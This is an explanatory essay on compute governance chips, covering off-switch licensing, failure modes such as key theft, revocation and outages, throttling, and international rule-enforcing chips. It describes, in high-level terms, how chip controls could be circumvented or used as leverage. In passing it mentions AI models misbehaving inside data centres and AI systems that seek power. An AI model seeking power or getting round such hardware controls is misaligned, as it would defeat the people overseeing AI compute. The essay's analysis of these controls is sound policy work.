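# Whether compute governance hardware should fail open or fail closed

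## The choice, and what engineers call a safe failure

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Its supporters focus on chips because they must be manufactured and shipped, and very few companies can make the best ones, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms around the world in seconds. Some proposals would add a governance chip, which is hardware in or beside a processor that checks whether the processor's use is authorised and can report on, limit or stop its work. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a version in which a security module blocks an AI chip that lacks valid firmware (the built-in software that operates the hardware) or an up-to-date operating licence. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September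 2026) still described this as a proposal.

Any such chip needs a rule for whether to stop or carry on when the check fails. The designers of door locks and train brakes faced the same choice before AI.

Suppose a data centre holds several thousand AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, each with a governance chip of the kind that *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes. The chip stores a usage allowance, a number that falls by one with every authorised operation. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a new random number and sends it through the data centre's operator to an authoriser, perhaps a national regulator. The authoriser normally sends back a licence valid only for that number. The chip checks the licence, and the allowance goes up again.

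One night no valid licence comes back, even after the operators repeat the request. Switching the machines off and on would make matters worse, because the allowance starts at zero whenever a chip powers up. The allowance keeps falling, and in Petrie's design the processor stops when it reaches zero. This happens whether the operators have done nothing wrong or have smuggled the accelerators into the country.

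### From the root of trust to the licence

The check uses digital signatures. The authoriser has two mathematically linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that anybody may have. It signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. A chip that stores only the public key can therefore recognise a genuine licence but cannot make one, and a thief who takes the chip apart will not find the private key.

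If owners could replace the public key in the chip, they would install their own and sign their own licences. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests storing the key in memory that nobody can modify, and Petrie would wire it into the circuit itself. This key is the root of trust, which the device trusts without further proof and uses to verify everything else.

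In large systems the root key rarely signs everyday messages. Its owner keeps the private half locked away and uses it to sign a certificate, a short statement that a second key belongs to, for example, the licensing office. The second key then signs the licences. The chip checks the licence against the office's key, then checks the certificate for that key against the root key. This series of signatures is called the trust chain, and if any signature in it is invalid, the whole check fails.

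A licence is a signed permission that expires after a set amount of time or use. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, it states how much computation the chip may do and gives the ID number of the one device it is for. It also has a serial number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used, so the owner cannot load old licences. A limit in calendar time requires a clock that the owner cannot turn back, but a limit on the number of operations does not.

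Sometimes the authoriser wants to withdraw trust before the expiry date, for instance because a key has leaked. This is called revocation, and it is usually done with a revocation list, a signed list of keys, certificates or programs that devices should no longer accept. A chip that hasn't received the updated list will keep accepting the leaked key until the key's certificate expires, so short expiry dates are a useful backstop. However, they also make everyone more dependent on the renewal service being up.

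### Four ways for the check to fail

A check can fail because of a compromise, a revocation, an expiry or an outage.

If someone steals the authoriser's private key, no checks fail at first. The thief can make unlimited valid licences, as Petrie notes, and every chip that trusts the key will accept them. Checks start to fail when the authoriser discovers the theft and withdraws the key, which disables the thief's licences along with those of every honest customer whose licence was signed with the same key.

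The authoriser may also revoke a licence for reasons unrelated to theft. A company may have broken its export terms, in which case the failed check is what the designers wanted. The authoriser could also put the wrong entry on the list by mistake, with the same effect on the chip.

Licences can lapse without anyone deciding that they should. An operator may forget to renew one, or a certificate higher in the trust chain may expire and invalidate every licence below it, including those with months left to run.

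An outage means that the chip cannot reach the authoriser, or that the authoriser cannot sign. Outages vary widely in length. Petrie treats a cut network link as something people can work around, with licences valid for days and, in an emergency, satellite links or storage devices carried in by hand. But if an attacker destroys every copy of the signing key, no new licences can be issued and the chips stop working permanently. Engineers call this bricking, which means making a device unusable permanently or until someone repairs it by hand. To guard against this, Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places.

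These causes are much harder to tell apart from inside the chip than from outside. The chip can detect that no message came, that a signature does not match, that a limit has passed or that a key is on the revocation list, but none of these signals establishes the cause. A message may be missing because a server broke, the authoriser refused or the owner pulled out the cable. A signature may not match because of forgery, a transmission error or an authoriser that switched keys before the chips had the new certificate. A licence may have expired because an outage lasted too long. The revocation list is the clearest signal, but it shows only that the authoriser withdrew a key, not whether this owner did anything to deserve it.

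### Open, closed and "safe"

When verification fails, a device that fails open keeps running, and one that fails closed halts. In a handbook chapter on resilient systems, Google's engineers illustrate the difference with access control lists, the files that specify who may use a service. If the list does not load, a system that fails open lets everybody in, and a system that fails closed lets nobody in. The engineers associate failing open with reliability and failing closed with security, and accept that the two goals conflict. A system built for maximum security should lock down whenever it cannot verify its own integrity, whether the cause is a broken disk or an attacker.

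"Fail-safe" can mean opposite things. In the lock trade, a "fail safe" lock unlocks when the power goes out and a "fail secure" lock stays locked, according to *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health. Unlocking is safe for a fire exit because people can get out, but a vault's owner would call its lock safe only if it stayed shut. Computer security uses the term as the vault's owner would, so its "fail-safe default" is to refuse access.

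An emergency exit can illustrate both kinds of safe failure. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* uses one as its example of a fail-safe default, because outsiders cannot come in through it and insiders may use it only in an emergency. The NIH bulletin also treats the two sides of a door differently. It calls for biocontainment rooms and other hazardous areas to be fail secure while still meeting the rules for letting people out. This works because the person fleeing and the burglar are usually on opposite sides of the door. A governance chip has no equivalent way to tell a legitimate user from a smuggler, because both present it with the same failed check.

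### When "off" is safe

Safety engineers use the term "safe state" for the condition in which a system does least harm after a fault. For many machines that condition is "off", and the railway air brake is the classic example. In the earliest air brakes, the locomotive pushed compressed air down a pipe to press the brakes against the wheels, so a burst hose left the train without brakes. George Westinghouse then reversed the design so that full pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off. Each car has its own tank of compressed air, and when the pressure in the pipe drops, a valve on the car lets air from the tank into the brake cylinder. A burst hose therefore stops the train, as does a broken coupling that splits the train in two.

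The arrangement does not cover slow leaks, which do not set off the emergency brakes. In July 2013, air leaked slowly from the brakes of a freight train left unattended above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. The train rolled about 7.2 miles and reached 65 mph, according to Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB).

Petrie's off-switch works like an air brake, with the licence in place of the air pressure. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places, behind shielding and without an internet connection, so the chips have to stop when no signal arrives.

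Stopping is a good response for a train because a stationary train seldom hurts anyone. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its designers have to make it fail-operational, meaning that it keeps doing its full job after a fault. It might, for example, have several engines with separate controls and fuel supplies. Degraded operation lies between these two, with the system keeping its most important functions and dropping the rest. Google gives the example of Gmail's simple mode, which loses styling and search suggestions but still opens mail. A governance chip could also degrade. O'Gara and colleagues allow for a chip that runs at reduced capacity once its licence has expired. A chip could also fall back to a baseline ruleset, a restrictive set of permissions, instead of halting.

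Whether a processor should fail open or closed depends on what it is being used for. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, points out that its processors are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar tracking and city traffic systems. NVIDIA was arguing against mandatory kill switches and has an obvious commercial interest, but its examples do show that shutting down a processor can cause harm. The proposals mostly target a narrower set of chips. CNAS would put its mechanisms primarily on specialised data-centre chips, which made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, by one estimate that O'Gara and colleagues cite. That would leave out the chip in a CT scanner, but a shutdown could still harm a hospital whose software runs on accelerators in somebody else's data centre, because the governance chip there cannot detect that the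 hospital depends on them.

### Refusing by default

The best-known argument for failing closed comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that listed eight design principles for computer security. One of them, fail-safe defaults, which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is that a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to permit it. A system that permits access by default blocks only what someone has thought to forbid.

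Saltzer and Schroeder's argument is mainly about how mistakes come to light. A programmer's error in a mechanism that grants permission will tend to refuse somebody who should have got in, and that person will complain, so the error gets fixed. They call this refusal "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected". An error in a mechanism that forbids access will tend to let in somebody who should have stayed out, which may never be noticed in normal use.

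This assumes that being refused does little harm. On a shared computer in 1975 that was usually true: a user who could not open a file went to the administrator and had it later that day. The loss was small, someone nearby could help, and nothing irreversible happened in the meantime. Without those conditions, quick detection is much less reassuring. If a hospital's computers stopped, everyone would notice at once, but patients would still be in danger.

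Saltzer and Schroeder recognized this. They counted "unauthorized denial of use" as one of three kinds of security violation, alongside the release and the alteration of information. They also noted that if an owner revokes permission while someone is using a file, letting that person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off immediately "may severely disrupt the user". They offered their principles as warnings, not as absolute rules.

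Engineers later applied the principle well beyond shared computers. Ruohonen (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed the literature on safe and secure defaults and found them in use in many contexts, with publications accelerating from about the mid-2010s, partly because internet-connected devices were poorly secured. People who build roots of trust are more guarded. OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines*, from an open-source project to design such chips, advise starting from the lowest privilege and adding to it, much as Saltzer and Schroeder would. But they recommend no general default for what a circuit should do after it detects a fault in the middle of an operation. Finishing the operation can deny an attacker useful information, but with some operations, such as producing a signature, continuing with faulty inputs can be catastrophic, so the designer has to decide case by case.

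### Two errors and a shared root

A governance chip can stop a device whose use is legitimate (a wrongful halt) or let a device run when its use is not authorised (a wrongful run). A chip that always failed open would never cause a wrongful halt over a failed check, but any smuggler could defeat it by unplugging a cable. A chip that always failed closed would stop the smuggler, but also everyone else whose licence server was down.

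Designers can compromise between failing open and failing closed by adding a grace period, the time a device may run after its last successful verification. A week-long grace period would keep an honest data centre running through most outages, but it would also let a thief use stolen chips for a week. As long as the chip cannot distinguish the two cases, reducing wrongful shutdowns will tend to increase unauthorised use, and vice versa. The way to avoid this tradeoff is to give the chip better information, such as through a second channel to the authoriser.

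Attackers can also cause failures on purpose. The OpenTitan guidelines describe tamper sensors that are sometimes too sensitive and keep resetting a healthy chip, so manufacturers traditionally include a fuse that disables a faulty sensor. An attacker would then target the fuse. If governance chips fail closed, someone who wants to hurt a data centre, and has no interest in unlicensed computing, could attack the licence server so that the chips block the data centre's computing. Google's engineers warn against letting an outside signal, which an attacker might fake, force an entire fleet of servers into an outage.

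The harm from either error depends heavily on how many devices share a root of trust. Ordinary faults strike chips separately, so when one accelerator breaks, its neighbours keep working and the operator can swap in a spare. Even so, O'Gara and colleagues point out that false alerts which are rare on any one chip could disrupt training on a cluster of thousands. But if every chip checks its licence against the same root, a single lapsed certificate or lost key, perhaps due to a clerical error, makes all of them fail together at every site. Spares don't help with this kind of fault, known as a common-mode failure, because they check the same root.

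A shared root spreads wrongful runs just as widely. Whoever steals its private key can license every chip that trusts it. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, "least common mechanism", advises designers to minimise whatever all users depend on. Following it would mean giving up some of the convenience of a single root. Petrie would use different authorisation keys for different batches of chips. Google keeps a separate root of trust in each location, so that it can declare one location untrustworthy and leave the others running. Its engineers say that if all their web servers shared one certificate, a break-in at a single site would force them to replace it urgently on every server, including those no attacker had touched.

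Splitting the root adds work, since each extra key needs its own guards and backups. It also protects only against faults in the keys. If all the batches renew through the same server, or run the same faulty checking software, they can still stop at the same time.

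## AI chips that stop when their licence runs out

Under offline licensing, an AI chip works only while it holds an unspent licence from a regulator or manufacturer. The chip checks the licence itself, without a live connection to the issuer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that licences could even be delivered by hand.

The idea grew out of export controls. When Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote the CNAS report in January 2024, smugglers were already getting AI chips past American restrictions. The three wanted a penalty that a regulator could apply to particular chips, for example when the owner had acquired them in breach of an export agreement or refused a legally required check. They compared the licence to the product key that unlocks paid software, and suggested an early trial on exports to places where chips were likely to be resold to forbidden buyers.

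In the same year, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND set out what such a scheme needs. O'Gara and colleagues summarise the requirements as a licence, a meter that tracks how much work the chip has done, and a "throttling action" that limits the chip once the licence is used up. The meter could record elapsed time, electricity, arithmetic or data sent to memory, and modern chips already track many of these. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 such mechanisms, reports that a chip in the RAND scheme drops to 1% of its performance when the licence expires, rather than stopping.

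### The firmware version

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, proposed a version in which the chip stops completely. It was meant to be quick to deploy. A firmware update could add licensing to chips that customers already owned, perhaps within a year, if the chips had certain common security features. NVIDIA's documentation suggested that its H100, a widely used AI chip, had them.

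When the chip starts up, it checks protected memory for a valid licence it has not used before. If it finds one, it records the serial number as used, adds the licence's allowance to its meter and starts work. The meter counts down in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and they closely track time in use. When the meter reaches zero, the chip checks for another licence. If there is none, it shows an error and does no computation until somebody supplies one. The paper's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for such a chip.

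Ideally the chip would hold several unused licences at once. If it restarts, the owner then loses only the time left on the current one, and four spares would keep the chip running for another month without contact with the regulator. But the owner could also use the spares to keep the chips running through a month when the regulator wants them stopped. Petrie calls this stockpiling and suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence from the chip that it has used its old licences before they issue more. That would keep the stockpile small, but spares also protect honest owners against an outage, so somebody still has to decide how many are reasonable.

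The paper also has a fallback for chips without suitable protected memory. At each start-up, the chip would generate random data and request new authorisation from the regulator. A year later, this fallback had become the main design.

### Thousands of dead man's switches

Firmware licensing relies on a single check, so an attacker with physical access to the chip has only that check to defeat. The 2025 design from the previous section's example replaces the single check with thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks. Each block needs its own licence and controls a simple but essential piece of the chip, such as some of the addition logic or a switch that routes data. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits packed around them.

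Most of the space in each block goes to the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use about 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or about 0.5%.

Each block generates its own random number, receives a signed licence for it and counts down its own allowance. The random number, known as a nonce, is 128 bits long, so it practically never repeats and an old licence can't be reused. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, the owner passes them to the authoriser, and the authoriser signs a licence for each one. A block halts the part of the chip it controls when its allowance reaches zero.

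A licence that stops the chip when it runs out is a dead man's switch, like the handle a train driver has to keep pressing for the train to move. Petrie chose this design because an "off" signal might never reach a hidden chip, and the people hiding it would try to block the signal. With this design, blocking signals to the chips only makes them stop sooner.

The argument is convincing for smuggled chips but much weaker for a data centre whose address the regulator knows, because an inspector can visit it and a court can order its power cut off. Petrie accepts that direct physical control of data centres is the most straightforward method, and presents the switch as a remedy for chips that end up somewhere with little oversight. But manufacturers would build the same circuit into every chip, so data centres the regulator already knows about would also get a dead man's switch intended for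 chips it can't locate.

Petrie counts wrongful halts as a security problem, and one stated goal is that nobody should be able to exploit the blocks to stop legitimate work. Having many blocks makes unlicensed use harder, because an attacker has to defeat most of them, but it doesn't help prevent wrongful halts, because a single dead block may be enough to spoil an honest owner's computation. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would lose at least one that year. Petrie expects manufacturers to manage this risk as they do for the other ready-made circuits in a chip, which seems reasonable for random defects. A mistake in the block's design is more worrying, because every chip would have it and nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture. The optional detectors, which would wipe a block's allowance when they sense an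 attempt to induce errors, could also be triggered when there is no attack, as other over-sensitive tamper sensors can.

Chips that stop when their licence runs out do not exist yet. In April 2026 Ansari rated hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", the category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make chips secure enough, and the new chips would then take several more years to spread. In the meantime, older chips would keep working without a licence, so evaders could use them and a mass halt would stop only part of the world's AI computing.

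### Stolen keys

The blocks are secure only if the authoriser's private key stays secret. Besides separate keys for each batch of chips, Petrie also suggests guarding against theft by keeping the key in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without releasing the key, and by requiring several independent parties to sign together.

All of these measures make a theft less likely or less damaging, but none can undo one. In the 2025 design the public key is part of the circuit, which Petrie prefers because nobody can then misconfigure it, by accident or on purpose. However, this also means nobody can replace it. After a theft, the authoriser could stop using the compromised key, but the thief would go on signing licences, so only the honest owners' chips would halt. The authoriser's least bad option might be to keep issuing licences and accept that it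 no longer controls that batch. A leaked key therefore makes the design fail open permanently, even though it fails closed when a message goes missing.

If the chips are divided into ten equal batches, each with its own key, one stolen key exposes a tenth of the fleet. This only works if the keys are stored in ten different places under different guards, because a thief who finds them all in one building can expose the whole fleet.

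The older firmware design handles a stolen key somewhat better. It keeps the regulator's public key in the firmware, so the manufacturer can replace that key with an update, and the chip's protection against older firmware stops anyone from reversing the change. Honest owners would install the update, and their chips would then reject the thief's licences even if somebody stole the hardware later. A smuggler who already had the stolen key would have no reason to install the update. The design also depends on a second key, which the manufacturer uses to sign firmware. Petrie points out that an attacker with this key could make modified firmware look legitimate, and modified firmware need not check for licences.

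A trust chain would be an obvious improvement to the 2025 design. Each block would store only a root key and use it to verify a licensing key that the authoriser replaced every few months. But the basic block counts operations and doesn't track time, so it couldn't detect that an old licensing key had expired. Designers would have to add a trustworthy clock or a protected record of the newest key to each of the thousands of blocks on a chip.

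The licensing key would also be harder to guard because it would be used so often. In one calculation Petrie assumes a million chips and two licences a day for every block. At 10,000 blocks per chip, that comes to 20 billion signatures a day, or around 230,000 a second. Nobody could sign at that rate with a key kept in a vault, so the authoriser would need many signing machines running around the clock, each with access to the key.

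### Destroyed keys

If every copy of the key is lost, the chips stop for good. The encrypted backups that Petrie proposes protect well against a fire or an attack at one site, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen, and someone has to look after the key that decrypts them. Requiring several parties to sign renewals makes theft harder, but if all of them must sign, any one of them can halt renewals by losing a key or withdrawing.

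Backup keys can't keep the chips running if nobody is willing or allowed to sign new licences. A legislature might abolish the agency that issues them, a court might forbid it to issue any during a lawsuit, or a new government might want the chips off. In each case the chips would stop when their licences ran out, just as they would if the keys had been destroyed.

One safeguard against this would be to leave emergency licences with a trusted third party. The firmware design allows it because a licence specifies only a chip, a serial number and an amount, so the regulator can sign it years ahead. In the 2025 design, no one can sign a licence until the chip has generated a random number for it, so the authoriser would have to give the third party the key itself.

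### Cut cables and power cuts

If the network fails, a courier can carry the data by hand. The random numbers from 10,000 blocks come to 160 kilobytes per chip, so one memory stick could hold the numbers for 100,000 chips. But the courier has to take the numbers out and bring the licences back, whereas the firmware design would need only one delivery. Some secure data centres have no outside connection by choice, and Petrie acknowledges that their operators may dislike letting any data out. A courier also can't help if the authoriser's own signing service has failed.

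Power cuts are a bigger problem. The allowance returns to zero at power-on, so a chip that has just received a month's licence loses all of it if the power fails. Normally the owner can just request another, but during a licensing outage the chip stays off until the outage ends, however long its licence was. The random numbers probably won't survive a power cut either, in which case any licences already with the courier become useless.

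Power and network failures are likely to happen together, since a storm or an earthquake can cause both. Batteries and generators help, but operators also restart machines on purpose for repairs and updates. If they restart each chip about once a month, about a tenth of the fleet will go down during a three-day licensing outage and stay down until it ends. A careful operator would postpone planned restarts, but any chips that crashed would still stay down until the outage ended.

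Recovery could be slow as well. After a very large power failure, every block needs a licence at the same time. A signing service with just enough capacity for two licences per block per day would take twelve hours to get the whole fleet running again.

An allowance that survived a restart would be better. Petrie explains in the 2024 paper that this requires memory that the chip can rewrite and the owner cannot, which is hard to provide once per chip, let alone in thousands of separate blocks. One variant of the 2025 block comes closer. It replaces the random number with the block's ID and a running count of licences, stored in memory where each bit can be written only once. About 2,000 bits would be enough for daily licences over five years. Because the authoriser can predict the next number, it could prepare licences in advance and the owner could keep a few spares for the next power cut,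 which brings back the stockpiling problem.

Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block on one chip, so that no single weakness unlocks all of it. This is sensible against attackers, but the chip then recovers from a power cut only when its most demanding blocks have their licences. One kind of block uses no cryptography and reveals a small part of a stored secret with every licence. Petrie budgets for roughly 100 licences over five years, assuming the chip is seldom reset, so frequent power cuts would gradually weaken the security of these blocks.

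### How long a licence should last

A simple model puts numbers on the trade-off between protecting honest owners from outages and giving a thief or a rule-breaker more time.

Suppose each licence lasts V days and each chip renews when its licence expires, with renewals spread evenly over time. Since the blocks count operations, V is the time a fully used chip takes to use up its licence. The time left on the fleet's licences is then spread evenly between zero and V days. An outage of D days halts every chip with less than D days left, which is a share D/V of the fleet, or all of it if D is larger than V. A chip stolen at a random moment has V/2 days left on average.

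In a three-day outage, a fleet with one-day licences stops completely by the end of the first day and loses 83% of the three days' work. With 30-day licences, only 10% of the chips stop, and the fleet loses 5% of the work. However, a stolen chip runs for an average of 15 days with a 30-day licence, compared with half a day with a one-day licence.

The V/2 average applies only to chips that stay plugged in, such as those of a customer who breaks the rules or those in a data centre that somebody seizes with the machines running. A thief who carries off one of the 2025 chips has to unplug it, which wipes the allowance, so the chip won't run at all. This is a benefit of the reset at power-on. Under the firmware design, a thief would also get any unused licences stored on the chip.

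The chips described so far renew at the last moment. If they instead renew a V-day licence every R days, well before it expires, every chip has at least V − R days left when an outage begins, so none stops until the outage has lasted that long. An unauthorised user who cannot renew the licence gets V − R/2 days of use on average.

| Licence length | Renewal | Share of fleet halted by a 3-day outage | Average unauthorised use |
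|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | at expiry | 100% | 0.5 days |
| 30 days | at expiry | 10% | 15 days |
| 30 days | every day | 0% | 29.5 days |
| 4 days | every day | 0% | 3.5 days |

Adding daily renewal to a 30-day licence makes the fleet nearly immune to outages, but almost doubles the average time a rule-breaker can keep using a chip. A four-day licence renewed daily is much more attractive, because it halts fewer honest chips than a 30-day licence renewed at expiry and also cuts off unauthorised ones sooner. Renewing only at expiry leaves some honest owners with almost no margin for an outage and lets some thieves run chips for nearly the full month. Daily renewal requires 30 times as many signatures as renewal every 30 days.

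The block in the 2025 design adds each new licence to whatever allowance is left, so a chip that received a four-day licence every day would build up a growing surplus. The authoriser could issue four days at the start and one-day top-ups afterwards, but a chip that sat idle would still accumulate allowance. Building a cap on the allowance into the block would fix this.

Ordinary software licensing already uses early renewal. Large organisations activate their copies of Windows through a server on their own network, and according to Microsoft's *Key Management Services (KMS) activation planning*, an activation lasts 180 days while each computer tries to renew every seven. The server could be down for over five months before any computer lost its activation. Microsoft can afford to be this generous because an unlicensed copy of Windows costs it a fee. A regulator worried about dangerous AI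 models could not give rule-breakers half a year. (Websites that use short-lived certificates have to strike the same kind of balance.)

Early renewal also doesn't solve the basic problem that a chip can't distinguish an outage from a refusal. A fleet that can run for three days without the authoriser will also run for at least three days after the authoriser wants it to stop. This delay matters in the emergencies Petrie has in mind, such as a leading lab discovering that a common way of building AI produces systems that seek power and can develop bioweapons. The last chips would stop on the fourth day with four-day licences, but would run for about a month with 30-day licences renewed daily.

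The length is written into each licence, so the authoriser can vary it by customer. It could give two weeks to a cloud company that serves hospitals and two days to an unfamiliar reseller in a country with a smuggling problem. I think this is a large advantage of licences over most other kinds of off-switch, but it depends on the authoriser knowing who its customers are, and smugglers would try to look like the trusted ones.

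Spreading renewals evenly across the chips in a single training run means that even a short outage can stop the run. If 1,000 chips have 30-day licences that renew at expiry, the first chip stops within 43 minutes of the start of an outage, and a run that needs all 1,000 stops with it unless the operator has a licensed spare. It would be better to renew all the chips in a run on the same day and spread the renewal days of different runs evenly across the month. A three-day outage would then halt only about one run in ten.

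### Slowing down instead of stopping

The RAND scheme's cut to 1% of normal performance is only a slightly milder penalty than a halt, since ten thousand chips would do the work of a hundred. That would ruin a smuggler's plans and most of an honest company's business, but the company might keep its most urgent services running if it could prioritise them.

Engineers could also make the chip slow down when its licence runs out instead of stopping. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that a full shutdown disables harmless work along with dangerous work and creates a single point of failure. They simulated an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre chip, and restricted parts of its memory system. Shrinking one of the chip's caches (fast memory close to the processor) to an eighth of its size cut prompt-processing speed by up to 80%, with almost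 no effect on how fast the chip generated the answer. Adding delay to the same cache slowed answer generation, with almost no effect on prompt processing. The restrictions required negligible extra circuitry.

Cutting a chip's performance by 80% is a weak punishment for smuggling, since someone with five times as many chips could roughly make up the loss. Ma and Forzani were mainly concerned with AI models that misbehave inside a data centre. In one version of their scheme, a trusted authority sends a signed message to turn the throttle on, so anyone who blocked the message would keep the chip at full speed. To work on hidden chips, the throttle would have to turn on automatically when a licence ran out.

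The commercial precedents also disable less than a dead man's switch would. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which let customers pay to switch on extra circuits already present in their server processors. Customers who didn't pay still had a working processor, so the scheme is poor evidence about chips that stop altogether. It was also unpopular, and Intel archived the supporting code in November 2025 and appears to have dropped the programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*.

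Licensing for NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, which lets several users share one graphics chip, works in nearly the opposite way to the 2025 off-switch. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* states that an unlicensed machine starts at full capability, slows down after 20 minutes and slows further after 24 hours. According to NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference*, the display eventually drops to three frames per second and CUDA, the NVIDIA platform that most AI software uses, stops working. Everything returns to normal once the machine obtains a licence.

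A similar starting allowance in a governance chip would make power cuts less of a problem. Twenty minutes would help little in a three-day outage, but a day or two would give operators time to send a courier. The chip would need protected memory to record how often it had used the allowance. Otherwise, operators could use the allowance repeatedly and never need a licence.

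## International rule-enforcing chips and what happens when no update is signed

Each licensing scheme in the previous section depends on a single authoriser. Rival states are unlikely to trust one another with that role, so an international agreement on AI would need chips that enforce shared rules without putting any one government in charge. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a design for such chips, called flexHEG.

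The design puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. Data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor, so it can check what the AI chip is doing. The enclosure detects attempts to break in. Some agreements would need only signed reports, for example that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train. Others would need enforcement, such as a cap on the size of training runs. To enforce a cap, each guarantee processor would attach a record of the computation so far to every result it passes on, and would block any step that took the total over the cap.

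David Dalrymple, who came up with the concept, originally imagined a device with flawless software and perfect physical protection. It would apply the agreed rules by itself, and no authority would need to know who owned it. Petrie and colleagues think early versions cannot achieve this. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, for instance, and nobody could justify so much trust in an untested device. Early rules will contain mistakes, so somebody has to be able to change them.

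### Rules that expire

An owner who dislikes a new rule can avoid it by not installing the update. To prevent this, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes giving every update a limited lifetime, such as three months, tracked by a clock in the device. If the owner hasn't installed a newer update by then, the device locks down. The first updates might last only a month so that bugs get fixed quickly. Later ones could last longer, unless AI started to develop so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

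In the basic arrangement, every member of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must sign each new update. The manufacturer loads the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. No state can then rewrite the rules alone, but a rule against a risk passes only if the approver least worried about that risk agrees. Majority voting would be faster, but the majority could use it to throttle a type of chip that mainly one country uses.

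Aarne and Petrie also considered voluntary updates, with each state proving which version its chips run and the others retaliating if it falls behind. If the chips can return to an older version, a state could install the new rules, prove it, and then secretly go back. If they can't, a state could wait until its rivals had updated and then be the only one still able to break the new rules. Expiry limits both strategies because the old version eventually stops working.

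The drawback is that these chips fail closed, possibly all at once. The licences in the previous section could expire on different days, so a three-day outage would halt only a tenth of the fleet. But if a rules update expires on a fixed date, a disagreement that lasts one day too long halts every chip. Replacing each three-month update after two months would give negotiators a month's margin, much as early renewal does for licences, but a state that wants the chips to stop can wait out the month.

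### A state that has freed its own chips

The threat of a lockdown would let any approver demand concessions from the others. Aarne and Petrie see a particular danger in a state that has secretly found a way around the guarantee processors on its own chips. It could refuse to sign the next update, and when the current one expired, everyone else's chips would lock down while its own kept running. This state would gain more the longer the lockdown lasted, whereas an ordinary outage hurts everyone, so everyone wants to end it.

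A cheating state could also gain an advantage without halting any chips. Suppose the agreement caps training runs and one state has escaped the cap. Once its rivals find out, they will want to lift the cap on their own chips to catch up, but the update that lifts it needs the cheating state's signature. If that state refuses to sign, its rivals can keep their data centres running only under the old rules. They could build new chips without guarantee processors, but that would take far longer than the three months an update lasts. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a one-sided failure could make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states.

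They use a simple game between two blocs to show why. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each side. If one side defects, a race begins, which ends in catastrophe for both with probability p. Otherwise, one side wins and gets U, and the other gets nothing. If the first defector's chance of winning, given no catastrophe, is q, defecting is worth U × (1 − p) × q. The agreement is stable as long as this is less than 1.

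Aarne and Petrie consider U = 1.5 and p = 0.1 reasonable, which makes the agreement stable if q is below 0.74. Under an agreement that relies on signed reports alone, the other side can respond as soon as it detects cheating, so q stays near 0.5 and defecting is worth only about 0.68. If the other side first has to break the locks on its own chips, q will be higher. At q = 0.9, defecting is worth about 1.2 and the agreement is no longer stable.

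The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If winning is worth 2, q has to stay below 0.56. In the model, losing to a rival is also no better than a catastrophe, which probably makes defection look less tempting than it would be. Still, the model gives a good reason to prefer an agreement that fails open, such as one based on reports, because both sides still have working chips if it breaks down.

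There are also arguments for enforcing rules rather than relying on reporting. When a reporting agreement breaks down, both sides can immediately turn all their computing to forbidden work, which could start a very fast and dangerous race. Enforced rules would also be more stable if a few hours of cheating were enough to win outright, although Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible in 2025.

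### Extending the old rules

Aarne and Petrie suggest making it easier to extend the current update than to pass a new one, so that a deadlock doesn't halt all the chips. In the simplest version, one approver's signature is enough for an extension. A state that had freed its own chips from the controls could then no longer switch off anyone else's, because any other approver could keep them running.

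This also lets a single approver undermine a new rule. Suppose new evidence of danger persuades all the approvers to sign a stricter update. One of them could secretly sign an extension of the old update and keep using it in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer update existed.

Requiring a majority for extensions would stop a lone cheat, but it would bring back some of the hostage problem. With three approvers, any two could refuse to extend and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage, for instance to force a reluctant state to share the benefits of AI or accept higher safety standards.

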